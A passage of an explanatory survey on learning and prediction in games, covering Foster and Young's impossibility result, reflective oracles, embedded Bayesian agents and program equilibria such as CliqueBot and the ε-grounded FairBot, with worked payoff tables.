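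A rational player randomises only when it is exactly indifferent. Say the Mismatcher thinks that the Matcher will play heads with probability 0.127. With *u* for the value it puts on each outcome, it is indifferent between heads and tails only if

0.127 *u*(buy cone) + 0.873 *u*(eat chips) = 0.127 *u*(drink coke) + 0.873 *u*(buy shake).

The forecast of 0.127 comes from the Mismatcher's initial beliefs and the moves so far. After any given number of rounds, only finitely many sequences of moves are possible, so the Mismatcher can make only finitely many forecasts. Each forecast gives one equation. If nature draws the Mismatcher's tastes at random from a continuous range, the probability that they satisfy any of these equations is zero. The Mismatcher therefore plays a definite move in every round, and so does the Matcher, by the same argument.

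The loop is easy to follow when both players use a simple learning rule. In the next table, each player forecasts the chance of heads from how often the other has played it, starting as though it had already seen one head and one tail. A win is worth $1, or $1.02 if the Matcher's coin shows heads, and a loss costs $1. When the forecast is 0.50, the extra $0.02 makes the Matcher choose heads and the Mismatcher choose tails.

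| Round | Matcher's forecast of heads | Matcher plays | Mismatcher's forecast of heads | Mismatcher plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | heads | 0.50 | tails |
| 2 | 0.33 | tails | 0.67 | tails |
| 3 | 0.25 | tails | 0.50 | tails |
| 4 | 0.20 | tails | 0.40 | heads |
| 5 | 0.33 | tails | 0.33 | heads |
| 6 | 0.43 | tails | 0.29 | heads |
| 7 | 0.50 | heads | 0.25 | heads |
| 8 | 0.56 | heads | 0.33 | heads |

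The Matcher's run of tails leads the Mismatcher to switch to heads in round 4. The Matcher then loses three times before its forecast adjusts and it switches too, which makes the Mismatcher's forecast badly wrong. The rules and payoffs fix every move in advance, but no forecast ever gives either side of the coin a probability above 80%.

In some games, no learning rule lets both players learn to predict each other. Foster and Young's theorem covers two-player zero-sum games in which every equilibrium gives each move some probability. Before play begins, each payoff is shifted by a random amount drawn from a narrow continuous range, and each player learns only its own payoffs. If the range is narrow enough, then with probability one at least one player never learns to predict the other, and play does not settle near an equilibrium. This holds for any prior, any way of learning from observed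 moves and any degree of patience.

"Never learns" means that the average squared error of the forecasts does not shrink to zero, so rare mistakes alone do not count as a failure to learn. In the published version, Foster and Young report that forecasts are substantially wrong in a positive fraction of rounds.

The economist James Jordan had already applied the indifference argument to players who ignore the future. Patient players are harder to analyse because they might reward and punish each other with definite moves that both can predict. To rule this out, Foster and Young suppose that both players forecast accurately. Each can get about zero by tossing a coin, and one player's gain is almost exactly the other's loss, so neither can expect much more than zero. If one player were nearly certain to make a particular move, the other could exceed that limit by winning that round and tossing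 coins from then on. Both must therefore randomise in every round over a long stretch. This again requires their payoffs to satisfy an exact equation, which has probability zero.

### Payoffs, near-optimal players and simpler rules

The theorem assumes that players are unsure of a rival's payoffs, which is realistic, and it needs only a little uncertainty. Its assumption that the possible payoffs form a continuous range is more doubtful. If only finitely many payoffs are possible, the true ones can have positive probability from the start, and the players may satisfy the equation exactly. *Belief Learning* explains that if players with suitable beliefs then learn to predict each other in matching pennies, their play converges to tossing fair coins. Wyeth and colleagues likewise point out that their own positive result does not allow payoffs to change by arbitrary real numbers.

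Computers store payoffs to a fixed number of digits, so a game between programs can technically fall outside Foster and Young's theorem. But there may still be billions of possible payoffs, and a result about endless play doesn't guarantee that a player will tell them apart in a reasonable time.

Foster and Young also judge a forecast against what this particular opponent will do. A player who doesn't know the opponent's tastes could meet a weaker standard by giving the right probabilities across all the tastes the opponent might still have. According to *Belief Learning*, players meet this standard in an equilibrium of the game with uncertain payoffs. The opponent's moves are deterministic but look random to the player, and further rounds never reveal enough about the opponent's tastes to change that. This is a kind of predictive success, but it doesn't tell the player what the opponent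 will do next.

Foster and Young's argument does not hold if the players are only nearly optimal. A player who accepts a tiny loss can randomise whenever two moves are nearly equal in value, so no exact equation has to hold. Foster and Young use players of this kind in *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium*. Each player holds a hypothesis about its opponent, tests it against recent moves and adopts a new one when it fails. Most of the time, the players' strategies are close to an equilibrium. But these players are not Bayesian learners, because they drop their old beliefs instead of updating them. For Bayesian players, Nachbar's conflict remains even if they are only nearly optimal.

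Players can also reach equilibrium, at least on average, with much cruder models of each other. Fictitious play, the rule in the table, treats even a sophisticated opponent as a coin with a fixed bias. In games like matching pennies, the share of rounds in which each player chooses heads converges to its equilibrium value. An outside observer could therefore predict the long-run averages while the players go on mispredicting each other's moves. In zero-sum games, a nearly optimal variant makes the players' actual strategies, not just their averages, converge to an approximate equilibrium.

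*Belief Learning* reports a theorem by Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell that for every learning rule that has limited memory and does not depend directly on the opponent's payoffs, there are games in which play fails to converge to an equilibrium.

A player may still do well without convergence. Drew Fudenberg and David Levine's "cautious fictitious play" does almost as well on average as the best single move in hindsight, whatever the opponent does. In matching pennies, its average payoff is at least about zero, even if the player never learns to predict the opponent.

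## Reflective oracles: how equals can hold consistent beliefs about each other

When players learn from each other's moves, each one's best response is often a strategy that the other never considered possible. A reflective oracle, an idealised device that no computer could fully implement, removes this difficulty. Equally powerful players who all consult the same oracle can assign correct probabilities to each other's moves and best-respond to them, using only strategies that the others considered possible.

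### Asking about a program that can ask back

In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions of a certain kind, including ones that no program can settle. The best-known example is the halting oracle, which reports whether a program ever stops. Fallenstein and colleagues point out that a halting oracle would not help in matching pennies. A program that uses one can predict any ordinary program but cannot, in general, predict another program that uses one too.

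A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it. Each question names a program, which may toss coins, and a number *p* between 0 and 1. It asks whether the program outputs 1 with probability greater than *p*. If the program always stops and outputs 0 or 1, the oracle follows these rules:

- If the probability is above *p*, it answers yes.
- If the probability is below *p*, it answers no.
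- If the probability is exactly *p*, it may give either answer, and may choose at random.

Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program itself will play heads with probability greater than one half, then plays tails if the answer is yes and heads if the answer is no. If its probability of heads were above one half, the oracle would always answer yes and the program would always play tails. If it were below one half, the program would always play heads. The only consistent value is one half, where the oracle may randomise. It answers yes half the time, so the program plays heads half the time. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) note in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that every reflective oracle must answer this program's question in this way.

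Changing the threshold does not help the contrarian. If it asks about 0.3 instead, it plays heads 30% of the time and the oracle answers yes 70% of the time. It can also ask a series of questions to narrow down its probability of heads, but Wyeth and colleagues explain that the random answers at the threshold stop it from finding the exact value. The oracle gives the right probability of heads but does not predict any particular toss.

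### Why consistent answers exist

The contrarian always plays heads if the forecast *x* of its probability of heads is below one half, and never does if *x* is above one half. Its response, the actual probability of heads, jumps from 1 to 0 without ever equalling the forecast, like the vote share in Scriven's example of the unpublishable poll. The rule for exact ties fills this gap by allowing any probability of heads from 0 to 1 when *x* is one half. The graph of responses then has no break, so it must cross the line on which response and forecast are equal.

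An oracle has to be consistent about every program at once, including programs that ask about each other. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that this is possible by imagining an infinite table. For every question, the table lists a probability that the oracle answers yes, and for every program, a probability that it outputs 1. They then define how to revise the table:

- The new probability of a yes is 1 if the old table puts the program's probability above *p*, and 0 if it puts it below. If the two are equal, any value is allowed.
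- The new probability for a program comes from looking one step ahead. If the program's next step is to toss a fair coin, for example, the new value is the average of the old values for the two states that could follow.

A table that is a permitted revision of itself describes a reflective oracle. An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one such table exists. The theorem applies only if the permitted revisions of each table form a set without gaps, so the oracle must be free to randomise at ties.

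Nash used Kakutani's original theorem in 1950 to prove that equilibria exist. Conversely, Fallenstein and colleagues show that for certain finite sets of questions, one can construct a game whose Nash equilibria supply the oracle's answers.

### Agents that treat each other as part of the world

Each agent that Fallenstein and colleagues describe has a program that models its whole world, and any other agents are part of that program. Game theory, by contrast, normally lists the players separately from everything else in a situation.

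An agent cannot choose its action by running this world program, because the program contains an opponent that might be doing the same thing. Suppose it has two actions, 1 and 0, with expected utilities *u*(1) and *u*(0) on a scale from 0 to 1. It writes a program *E* that outputs 1 with probability

(*u*(1) − *u*(0) + 1) / 2.

The probability that *E* outputs 1 is above one half exactly when action 1 is better. The agent asks the oracle whether it is above one half, then takes action 1 if the answer is yes and action 0 if it is no. The agent never runs *E*, so it always stops after one question.

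In matching pennies, let action 1 be heads, and let a win be worth 1 and a loss 0. If the Mismatcher plays heads with probability *q*, the Matcher's expected utility is *q* from heads and 1 − *q* from tails, so its program *E* outputs 1 with probability *q*. If the Matcher plays heads with probability *r*, the Mismatcher's version of *E* outputs 1 with probability 1 − *r*. If *q* were above one half, the Matcher would always play heads, so the Mismatcher would always play tails and *q* would be 0, which is a contradiction. Every other case leads to a similar contradiction unless *q* and *r* are both one half.

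Fallenstein and colleagues prove that in any game of this kind, the agents' probabilities form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle answers their questions consistently. The ordinary account of mixed strategies doesn't explain where a deterministic program gets its randomness, or why a player who is indifferent between heads and tails would mix them 50–50. Here the oracle supplies the randomness, and only the 50–50 mixture is consistent with the other player's reasoning.

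Correct beliefs are not enough to produce cooperation. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs divided by 3 to fit the required scale, defecting adds one third to an agent's utility whatever the opponent does. With defection as action 1, *E* outputs 1 with probability two thirds, so the agent defects. It defects even against an exact copy of itself, because it compares the two actions by changing its own move in the world program while keeping the copy's move fixed. This is causal decision theory, in which an action's value depends only on its effects.

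### A strategy class that contains its own best responses

The agents in that construction know each other's programs, but Kalai and Lehrer's players do not, so they need priors that contain a grain of truth. The class of grim trigger strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma meets this condition. Leike and colleagues point out that adding tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, is enough to violate it, because a player's best response may no longer be in the class. Adding that best response changes the other player's beliefs and therefore its best response, which may also be missing from the class.

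Leike and colleagues solve this by considering all programs that can toss coins and consult one particular reflective oracle. They show in three steps that this class contains its own best responses.

1. Every program becomes a strategy. It reads the moves so far and outputs the next one. If there is a chance that it will run forever, the oracle shares out the missing probability among the possible moves. The class therefore includes every computable strategy.
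2. Each player has a prior that gives every strategy in the class some positive probability, for instance with more for shorter programs. Its forecast is an average over all the strategies, weighted by its current beliefs. A program with access to the oracle can produce this forecast, so the forecast is itself a strategy in the class.
3. The player can calculate the value of each move as precisely as it likes, but it may never be able to tell whether two values are exactly equal or differ by some tiny amount. It therefore lets the oracle choose, using the same formula as before. The oracle picks the better move if there is one, and either move will do if there is a tie. The best response is therefore also in the class.

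A rational player always has a deterministic best response as well, but to follow it, the player would have to break every tie in a fixed way. Leike and colleagues note that programs with the oracle typically cannot do this, so players in this class sometimes randomise even though rationality does not require it.

Wyeth and colleagues found that the 2016 paper had not fully proved the result for Kalai and Lehrer's original setting, and they supplied a proof. It covers any computable repeated game in which each player knows its own payoffs, has a prior over the whole class and best-responds to that prior. With probability one, play eventually gets as close as desired to that of an approximate Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, and stays that close. In matching pennies, players who care very little about the future end up choosing heads or tails with almost equal probability. Wyeth and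 colleagues also show that the players don't need to know that the others are Bayesian too, which Leike and colleagues had thought necessary.

### Players who do not know the game

A grain of truth is not enough if the players also have to learn what game they are playing. Leike and colleagues give an example in which two Bayesian players see only their own rewards, and don't know that they are playing matching pennies or even that they have an opponent. The Matcher repeats heads, heads, tails, and the Mismatcher always plays heads, so the Matcher wins two thirds of the rounds. The Mismatcher could win every round by playing tails, tails, heads.

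It never tries this, because its prior makes it almost certain that departing from "always heads" would end its rewards forever. Winning a third of the time seems better than that risk. The Matcher has a similar belief about departing from its own pattern. Both players learn to predict their rewards correctly, but they never see evidence against their beliefs about the moves they avoid. They never approach an equilibrium, even though each gave the true situation a positive probability from the start.

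Thompson sampling makes players explore more. A player picks one of its hypotheses at random, with a probability equal to its current belief in that hypothesis, rather than best-responding to all of them at once. It then acts for a while as though that hypothesis were certainly true, updates its beliefs and picks again. Each stretch must cover most of the future reward that the player cares about, a share that rises towards 100% as the game goes on. A Mismatcher that uses this method will sometimes act on the hypothesis that playing tails is safe, and so learn that it is true.

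The 2016 paper and Wyeth and colleagues both prove that if every player uses Thompson sampling over the class, the probability that each player is within any chosen distance of a best response tends to 1 in any computable game. This holds for any number of players, and the game doesn't have to consist of repeated rounds.

This guarantee has three limits. It compares what a player can expect with the best it could achieve *from its current position*, so a player that permanently damages its prospects while exploring can still meet the standard. The players also may not learn how the others would react in situations that never arise. Finally, the theorem gives no bound on how long convergence takes.

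### How the class avoids the impossibility theorems

Wyeth and colleagues explain that their class of strategies meets all of Nachbar's conditions except purity. Purity requires that, for every randomising strategy in the class, the class also contains a deterministic one that plays only moves the original might make.

The proof uses another contrarian. All the programs in the class are numbered, and in round *t* the contrarian asks the oracle which move program *t* is more likely to make, then plays the other one. Any deterministic program in the class has a number, say 500, and in round 500 the contrarian is certain to play the opposite of that program's move. No deterministic program in the class can therefore make only moves that the contrarian might make, so purity fails.

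Nachbar's proof also does not apply here, because without a deterministic best response in the class there may be no evil twin.

Wyeth and colleagues reply to Foster and Young that the class contains only countably many strategies, each with positive probability, so it cannot allow for payoffs shifted by arbitrary real numbers. Almost all real numbers are uncomputable, so no program could store such a payoff.

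They also argue that the indifference argument fails within their class. Every forecast averages over programs that may never stop, and the oracle fills in their missing probabilities. This can shift the forecasts enough to make heads and tails exactly equal in value, which is the indifference that Foster and Young ruled out.

### What the players have to share

The shared oracle provides the coordination that Nachbar thought must happen before the first round. The Battle of the Sexes has three equilibria, in which both players choose *a*, both choose *b*, or both randomise. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that for every Nash equilibrium of such a game, there is a reflective oracle that leads the agents to play it. Choosing an oracle therefore settles which equilibrium they play. If one player consulted an oracle that led to *a* and the other used one that led to *b*, each would confidently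 but wrongly expect their choices to match.

Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle a critical assumption and find it hard to justify for people. They speculate that it may be reasonable for members of a common culture or for parts of a single mind. Two AI systems made by different companies would have no obvious reason to share an oracle.

No program can compute a reflective oracle, but Leike and colleagues prove that at least one is limit-computable. A program can keep revising its guesses at the oracle's answers so that they converge on the true values, though there is no way to tell how close a guess is. Their method starts with a few questions, rough answers and a short limit on how long each program may run. It checks whether the answers are consistent so far, then adds another question, doubles the precision and extends the time limit. If it reaches a dead end, it goes back and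 changes earlier answers. Each stage has only finitely many options, so the method revises it only finitely often.

Players who stop this process after a fixed time are predicting with an ordinary program. A contrarian with slightly more time can run the same program and do the opposite of what it predicts, as in the example with 1,000 and 1,030 steps. Approximating the oracle more closely only increases the time a contrarian needs to do this.

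### Agents that also predict their own actions

The agents described so far learn nothing about other agents from their own moves. Wyeth and colleagues show how to use a reflective oracle to build Self-AIXI, an idealised agent that forecasts its own future moves instead of planning them. Even Self-AIXI learns nothing about others this way, because it keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world.

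Meulemans and colleagues combine the two in a framework called embedded universal predictive intelligence. Each of an agent's hypotheses describes a whole universe, including the agent's own program. The agent predicts its own actions and what it will observe, and updates its beliefs on both. It then chooses the action with the highest expected reward *given that it takes that action*. This is a form of evidential decision theory, which treats an agent's choice as evidence about the world, including about other agents that may reason the same way.

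One of their examples shows how this can lead to cooperation. Two identical agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly, with the payoffs used earlier (2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection). They care only about the current round, so neither is motivated by the prospect of future punishment or cooperation. They don't know that they are identical, but each assigns some probability to the other being a copy of itself, and the rest to the other's strategy being an independent draw from a large pool.

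Let *b* be an agent's current probability that its opponent is a copy, and *c* the probability that an independent opponent would cooperate. The expected payoffs are

- 2*b* + 2*c*(1 − *b*) from cooperating, and
- *b* + (1 + 2*c*)(1 − *b*) from defecting.

The difference is 2*b* − 1, so the agent cooperates once it thinks its opponent is more likely than not to be a copy. Each round in which both make the same move is evidence that they are copies. Suppose the initial probability is 10% and each further round of mutual defection halves the share of strategies in the pool that would have defected every time.

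| Rounds of mutual defection so far | Probability that the opponent is a copy | Next move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | defect |
| 1 | 18% | defect |
| 2 | 31% | defect |
| 3 | 47% | defect |
| 4 | 64% | cooperate |

Both agents switch in round 5 and cooperate from then on. But if 20% of the strategies in the pool would go on defecting forever, the probability that the opponent is a copy never rises above about 36%, and the agents never cooperate.

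The agents must also really be alike. If one started at 15% instead of 10%, it would switch a round earlier, while the other was still defecting. Their moves would differ, both would conclude that they were not copies, and they would defect forever. These agents can also be exploited. Against a program that always defects, the agent in the table cooperates once, in round 5, and gets nothing in return.

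Meulemans and colleagues prove a more general theorem: in repeated games, embedded agents come close to a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent best-responds to its own beliefs, including beliefs about what its action implies about the others, and what happens never contradicts those beliefs. The theorem requires the agents to give positive probability to the true universe, which contains them, and to every possible history of play. Agents that treat their own strategy as unrelated to everyone else's behave like ordinary Bayesian players and approach a Nash equilibrium. The additional cooperation therefore comes from prior beliefs that link an agent's program to the programs of others.

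Meulemans and colleagues defend such priors by arguing that a universe with two copies of one program has a shorter description than one with two different programs, so a prior that favours short descriptions also favours similar agents. They also prove that a prior of this kind always makes an agent's own program informative about its environment. This supports giving copies some extra weight, but does not show that the weight will be large enough for cooperation in any particular game.

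Cooperation in a single round needs a further assumption. An agent that is certain to cooperate still needs a belief about what would happen if it defected. Meulemans and colleagues suppose there is a tiny chance that both agents defect together, and let that chance shrink to zero. The agent then believes that its opponent would defect if it defected itself, so cooperating is best. If the tiny chance were instead that the agent defects while its opponent cooperates, the agent would expect a payoff of 3 from defecting and would defect. Agents that always cooperate never see what happens when they defect, so they cannot learn from experience which belief is right.

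An ordinary agent can learn to cooperate in the same way if it suspects that its environment copies its moves. It would falsely believe that cooperating *causes* its opponent to cooperate, but its calculations would be the same. Meulemans and colleagues accept that ordinary and embedded agents can reach the same subjective equilibria once they have to learn the rules of their environment, but claim that the embedded agent's prior has a more natural justification.

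They extend reflective oracles to cover universes, so that agents can give the true universe a positive probability. They also construct an alternative, the reflective universal inductor, which predicts what comes next using a weighted average of programs that can themselves consult it. It does not have to invent outputs for programs that never stop, but all the agents must share one prior and can plan only a limited number of steps ahead.

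Neither device solves the problem of untested beliefs. When the agents must learn their rewards, *any* set of deterministic strategies forms a subjective embedded equilibrium under some set of beliefs, because an agent can keep believing that every alternative would be disastrous. Meulemans and colleagues suggest adapting Thompson sampling to embedded agents, but leave this to future work.

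## Program equilibrium: cooperation between programs that read or run each other

Agents that share a reflective oracle can assign correct probabilities to each other's moves and still defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Programs that read each other's code can do better, because each can make its cooperation depend on the other's code.

In an open-source game, each player submits a program that reads the other's source code and outputs a move. In a program equilibrium, neither player could gain by submitting a different program. In the interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Filan (2026) points out that the programs may just follow their instructions without calculating expected payoffs.

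The rules also have to cover programs that run forever. Duclaux and colleagues allow only sets of programs in which every program halts against every other. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, Oesterheld (2022) also allows a program that never halts to count as defecting by default.

### Recognising an exact copy

CliqueBot cooperates if its opponent's source code is identical to its own, and defects otherwise. Oesterheld traces this program to Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988. Rubinstein and Moshe Tennenholtz proposed it again later, and Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" in 2004.

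Suppose that Player 2 submits CliqueBot. With the payoffs used earlier, Player 1 has these options.

| Player 1 submits | Player 1's program | CliqueBot | Player 1's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | cooperates | cooperates | 2 |
| any other program that defects | defects | defects | 1 |
| any other program that cooperates | cooperates | defects | 0 |

Player 1 does best by submitting CliqueBot too. The same is true for Player 2, so two CliqueBots form a program equilibrium in which both cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if a game has an equilibrium in which no player randomizes, programs that always make those moves are also in equilibrium. Two DefectBots therefore form another program equilibrium.

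CliqueBot avoids the regress because it compares its opponent's source code with its own and never runs its opponent. It also doesn't need to predict a contrarian, since it defects against every program except exact copies of itself.

But a single extra space or comment in either program makes both defect, and each player gets 1 instead of 2. Oesterheld gives Filan another example, in which one player writes "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and the other writes "if the programs are different, defect, else cooperate". Players who can talk beforehand can agree on the exact text, and two copies of the same AI model would match anyway. Matching is much harder for people who write complicated programs separately.

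Nakayama generalises CliqueBot to a "kinship-recognizing" program, which also cooperates with programs that are similar to it in a precisely defined way. The players still have to agree on what counts as similar. Cruder checks are easy to exploit. In an early tournament of such programs, many entries looked for particular words in the opponent's code. Oesterheld, recalling the tournament to Filan, said that the winning program contained those words and defected anyway.

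### Too many equilibria

A program like CliqueBot can sustain many outcomes besides mutual cooperation. It checks whether the opponent has submitted the expected program. If so, it plays its part in a particular outcome, and otherwise it punishes the opponent.

Tennenholtz proved a "folk theorem", named after similar results about repeated games, that says which outcomes are possible. As Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, state it, a program equilibrium can produce a set of average payoffs if and only if

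- the players could produce those payoffs by choosing their moves independently, at random if necessary, and
- each player gets at least its minimax payoff, which is the lowest amount the others can hold it to when it responds as well as it can.

In a two-player game, the minimax payoff is also the most that a player can guarantee itself by randomising. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it is 1. Suppose Player 2 always cooperates and Player 1 cooperates only some of the time.

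| Player 1 cooperates | Player 1's average payoff | Player 2's average payoff | Possible in equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| always | 2.0 | 2.0 | yes |
| 60% of the time | 2.4 | 1.2 | yes |
| 50% of the time | 2.5 | 1.0 | yes |
| 40% of the time | 2.6 | 0.8 | no |

In the 60% case, Player 2 would also like to defect, but Player 1's program always defects if Player 2's program changes in any way. Player 2 would then get at most 1, so it accepts a payoff of 1.2.

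In matching pennies, the theorem adds no new outcomes, because the only possible result is still an average of zero for each player. Reading each other's source code helps only when the players can gain from cooperating.

The players have to agree on how to share any gains. If Player 1 submits a program for the 60% outcome and Player 2 submits one for its mirror image, each program meets an opponent it wasn't written for. Both defect and each player gets 1, although either outcome would have given each of them at least 1.2. Oesterheld tells Filan that game theorists often see folk theorems as good news, but he has mixed feelings because the theorems also allow very bad outcomes, in which a player does barely better than if everyone else punished it as severely as possible.

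### Simulating the opponent

A program can avoid the problem of stray spaces by checking what its opponent does instead of how its code is written. The obvious way to do this is to run the opponent's program on its own source code and copy the resulting move. If one player publishes this program first, the other does best by cooperating, since cooperating earns 2 and defecting earns 1. But if both players submit it, neither program halts, as in the opening example.

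Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, found a simple repair. His program, the ε-grounded Fair Bot or "grounded bot" for short, works as follows.

1. With a small probability ε, it cooperates without looking at its opponent.
2. Otherwise, it runs the opponent's program on its own source code and copies the resulting move.

Suppose two grounded bots meet and ε is 0.05. Each program call has a 5% chance of ending the chain, so a chain contains 1/0.05 = 20 calls on average. About half the chains end within 14 calls, and about one in 170 is longer than 100. The last call cooperates and each earlier call copies the move of the one after it, so the real program cooperates however long the chain is. The other player's program cooperates for the same reason.

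Grounded bots avoid the earlier step-counting argument because each one simulates its opponent with fresh random choices, and that simulation can be much shorter than the opponent's real computation.

Now suppose that the opponent is DefectBot. It gets 3 when the grounded bot cooperates outright and 1 when the bot copies its defection, which averages

3ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 2ε = 1.10.

It would have got 2 by cooperating. Defecting only some of the time doesn't pay either. If an opponent defects with probability *q*, it gains *q* on average from its own defections, but the grounded bot then defects with probability (1 − ε)*q*, and each of those defections costs the opponent 2. Its average payoff is

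2 + *q* − 2(1 − ε)*q* = 2 − *q*(1 − 2ε).

As long as ε is below one half, this is highest when *q* is zero, so two grounded bots are in equilibrium. Even a contrarian, which runs the grounded bot and does the opposite, defects about 51% of the time and averages only 1.54.

The limit on ε depends on the payoffs. In his 2022 note, Oesterheld uses a Prisoner's Dilemma in which a player gets 3 from mutual cooperation and 4 from defecting against a cooperator. In that game, ε can be as high as two thirds.

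An opponent can't exploit the grounded bot by cooperating only in simulations, because it receives the same input in a simulation as in the real game. A program that could detect simulations some other way, such as by checking a clock, could exploit the bot.

The choice of ε is a compromise between speed and protection.

| ε | Average calls per chain | DefectBot's payoff | Grounded bot's payoff against DefectBot |
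|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 | 1.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 1.10 | 0.95 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1.02 | 0.99 |

The grounded bot can always be exploited to some extent, since it sometimes cooperates with a defector. Tit-for-tat is similar, because it loses a little to a constant defector in the first round. Oesterheld makes the comparison exact by treating the chain of calls as an imaginary repeated game in which the last call is the first round. He turns other strategies for repeated games into programs in the same way, and proves that the programs inherit properties of those strategies. The method only works for strategies that depend only on the opponent's last move. It doesn't cover grim trigger, for example, which has to remember whether anyone has ever defected.

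Filan objects that the long exchange between two grounded bots is wasteful, because its result is obvious from the start. Oesterheld replies that the software running them could recognise common cases and skip the intermediate calls. Without such a shortcut, the extra computation could matter if each call runs a large AI model.

The grounded bot also cooperates with CooperateBot, which always cooperates, although defecting would earn 3 instead of 2. Oesterheld suggests to Filan that this can be sensible against someone who knows the theory. Such a player might choose at random from a series of programs. The first is CooperateBot, the second cooperates only with opponents that cooperate with CooperateBot, the third tests how opponents treat the second, and so on. An opponent that exploits CooperateBot then risks losing the second program's cooperation. In a tournament, though, Oesterheld thinks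 that most unconditional cooperators would just be badly written programs, and that exploiting them would usually earn more.

### Three or more players

With three players, a grounded bot would naturally simulate both of its opponents. Each simulated program then simulates two more, and so on. If ε is 0.05, there are on average 1.9 simulations at the first level, 3.6 at the second and more than 600 at the tenth. Cooper and colleagues show that the process has at most a 5.3% chance of halting. An ε above one half would fix this, but the programs would then mostly cooperate without simulating their opponents.

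Simulating one opponent, chosen at random, is sometimes enough. In a three-player version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a program can copy whatever that opponent does, because defecting punishes everyone. This doesn't work when a punishment has to target a specific player. Cooper and colleagues describe a game in which Players 2 and 3 can each either give 3 to everyone, including themselves, or keep 8. Player 1 can punish one of them only by transferring 3 from that player to the other. If Player 1's program simulates Player 2 and sees a defection, it can't tell whether Player 2 defected unprovoked or to punish Player 3.

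Cooper and colleagues solve both problems by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers between 0 and 1. The position of the first number below ε determines which round of an imaginary repeated game the programs are in. If ε is 0.05 and the list begins 0.62, 0.31, 0.03, the first number below ε is in the third position.

- The third number is the first one below 0.05, so the real programs are in round 3.
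- To see what happened in round 2, each program simulates all the programs with the first number removed, so that the list begins 0.31, 0.03.
- To see what happened in round 1, it removes the first two numbers. The list then begins with 0.03, so the simulated programs make their opening moves without simulating anyone.

Every simulation stops at the same number, so no branch can go on forever. Many of the simulations are identical, and rerunning them each time would still make the average running time infinite. Storing each result the first time it is computed makes the average running time finite, and it then grows only polynomially as ε shrinks.

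Each program can now read the whole imaginary history, including who defected first. Cooper and colleagues prove that, with shared randomness, programs of this kind can sustain any achievable outcome that gives every player strictly more than its minimax payoff. The programs can also coordinate their random choices, so in the Battle of the Sexes a shared coin toss can decide whether both players choose *a* or both choose *b*. Oesterheld tells Filan that this may make it easier to agree on an equilibrium, because the players can compromise between any two outcomes.

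The method requires a good deal of prior agreement. If the programs use slightly different values of ε, they still halt, but they no longer exactly match a repeated game. They also need the same source of random numbers, and Filan points out that the real world has many public sources to choose from. Finally, they have to punish any program that uses private random numbers, because the others could not reproduce its choices.

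### When programs toss their own coins

Without shared randomness, each program has to run its simulations on its own list of random numbers. The programs then simulate different histories, which makes it hard for them to punish anyone together.

Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with three pirates dividing 30 gold pieces. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. If only one defects, the defector gets 14 and the others get nothing, unless both of the others hire lawyers, in which case each pirate gets 9.

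With a shared list, the other two detect a defection together and both hire lawyers. With separate lists, Pirate 1 can defect with probability ¾ and arrange its random choices so that each of the others sees the defection at most ¾ of the time, independently. Both hire lawyers in at most 9/16 of games, and Pirate 1 gets 9 in those. In the rest it averages 13, because it gets 14 when it defects and 10 when it cooperates. Its overall average is

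(9/16) × 9 + (7/16) × 13 = 10.75,

which is more than the 10 it would get by always cooperating. If the others punish it by defecting instead, it still averages about 10.66. Cooper and colleagues prove that, given a mild condition about halting, no programs that learn about each other only by simulation can sustain full cooperation here without shared randomness.

This is a problem only when punishments have to happen together. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting lowers the opponent's payoff by 2 whatever the opponent does, and the punishments in Player 1's transfer game add up in a similar way. For games like these, Cooper and colleagues recover the folk theorem even with private randomness.

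Programs can sometimes do better if only one of them simulates the other. In another of their examples, Player 1 can keep $3 or send it to Player 2, in which case it doubles to $6. Player 2 can then be fair and return $4, or be greedy and keep everything. Suppose Player 1's program simulates Player 2's once and sends the money if the simulated program is fair. Player 2 can gain by being greedy a quarter of the time. It then receives the money in 75% of games and keeps an average of $3 in those games, so it averages $2.25 overall, compared with $2 if it is always fair.

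If Player 1's program instead runs two independent simulations and requires both to be fair, the same strategy earns Player 2 only about $1.69. Always being fair is then Player 2's best option. Player 1 can run both simulations without starting an endless chain because Player 2's program is just an instruction to be fair and doesn't simulate Player 1 in return. Player 2 benefits from being easy to predict, since Player 1 would otherwise keep the money.

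Cooper and colleagues leave open exactly which outcomes simulation can sustain without shared randomness.

### Do different cooperative programs cooperate with each other?

Players who write their programs separately may choose different methods. One might submit a grounded bot while the other submits FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will. In his 2022 note, Oesterheld proves that these two programs cooperate and are in equilibrium. The same holds for every pairing of the grounded bot, FairBot and two related bots, provided their settings meet one condition.

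The argument is simplest for a relative of FairBot that cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent will cooperate". The proof is short when the opponent is a grounded bot. A grounded bot either cooperates outright or copies the other program's move, so it cooperates if the FairBot relative does. The FairBot relative finds this proof and cooperates, and so the grounded bot cooperates too.

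The condition concerns PrudentBot, which is designed to avoid cooperating with programs that cooperate unconditionally. It therefore also checks that its opponent would defect against DefectBot. A grounded bot with an ε of 0.05 defects against DefectBot only 95% of the time. If PrudentBot requires a higher probability than that, it defects, and the grounded bot then defects 95% of the time. Oesterheld avoids this by letting PrudentBot cooperate with an opponent that has a small chance of cooperating with DefectBot.

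CliqueBot is not compatible with any of these programs, because it defects against everything but its copy.

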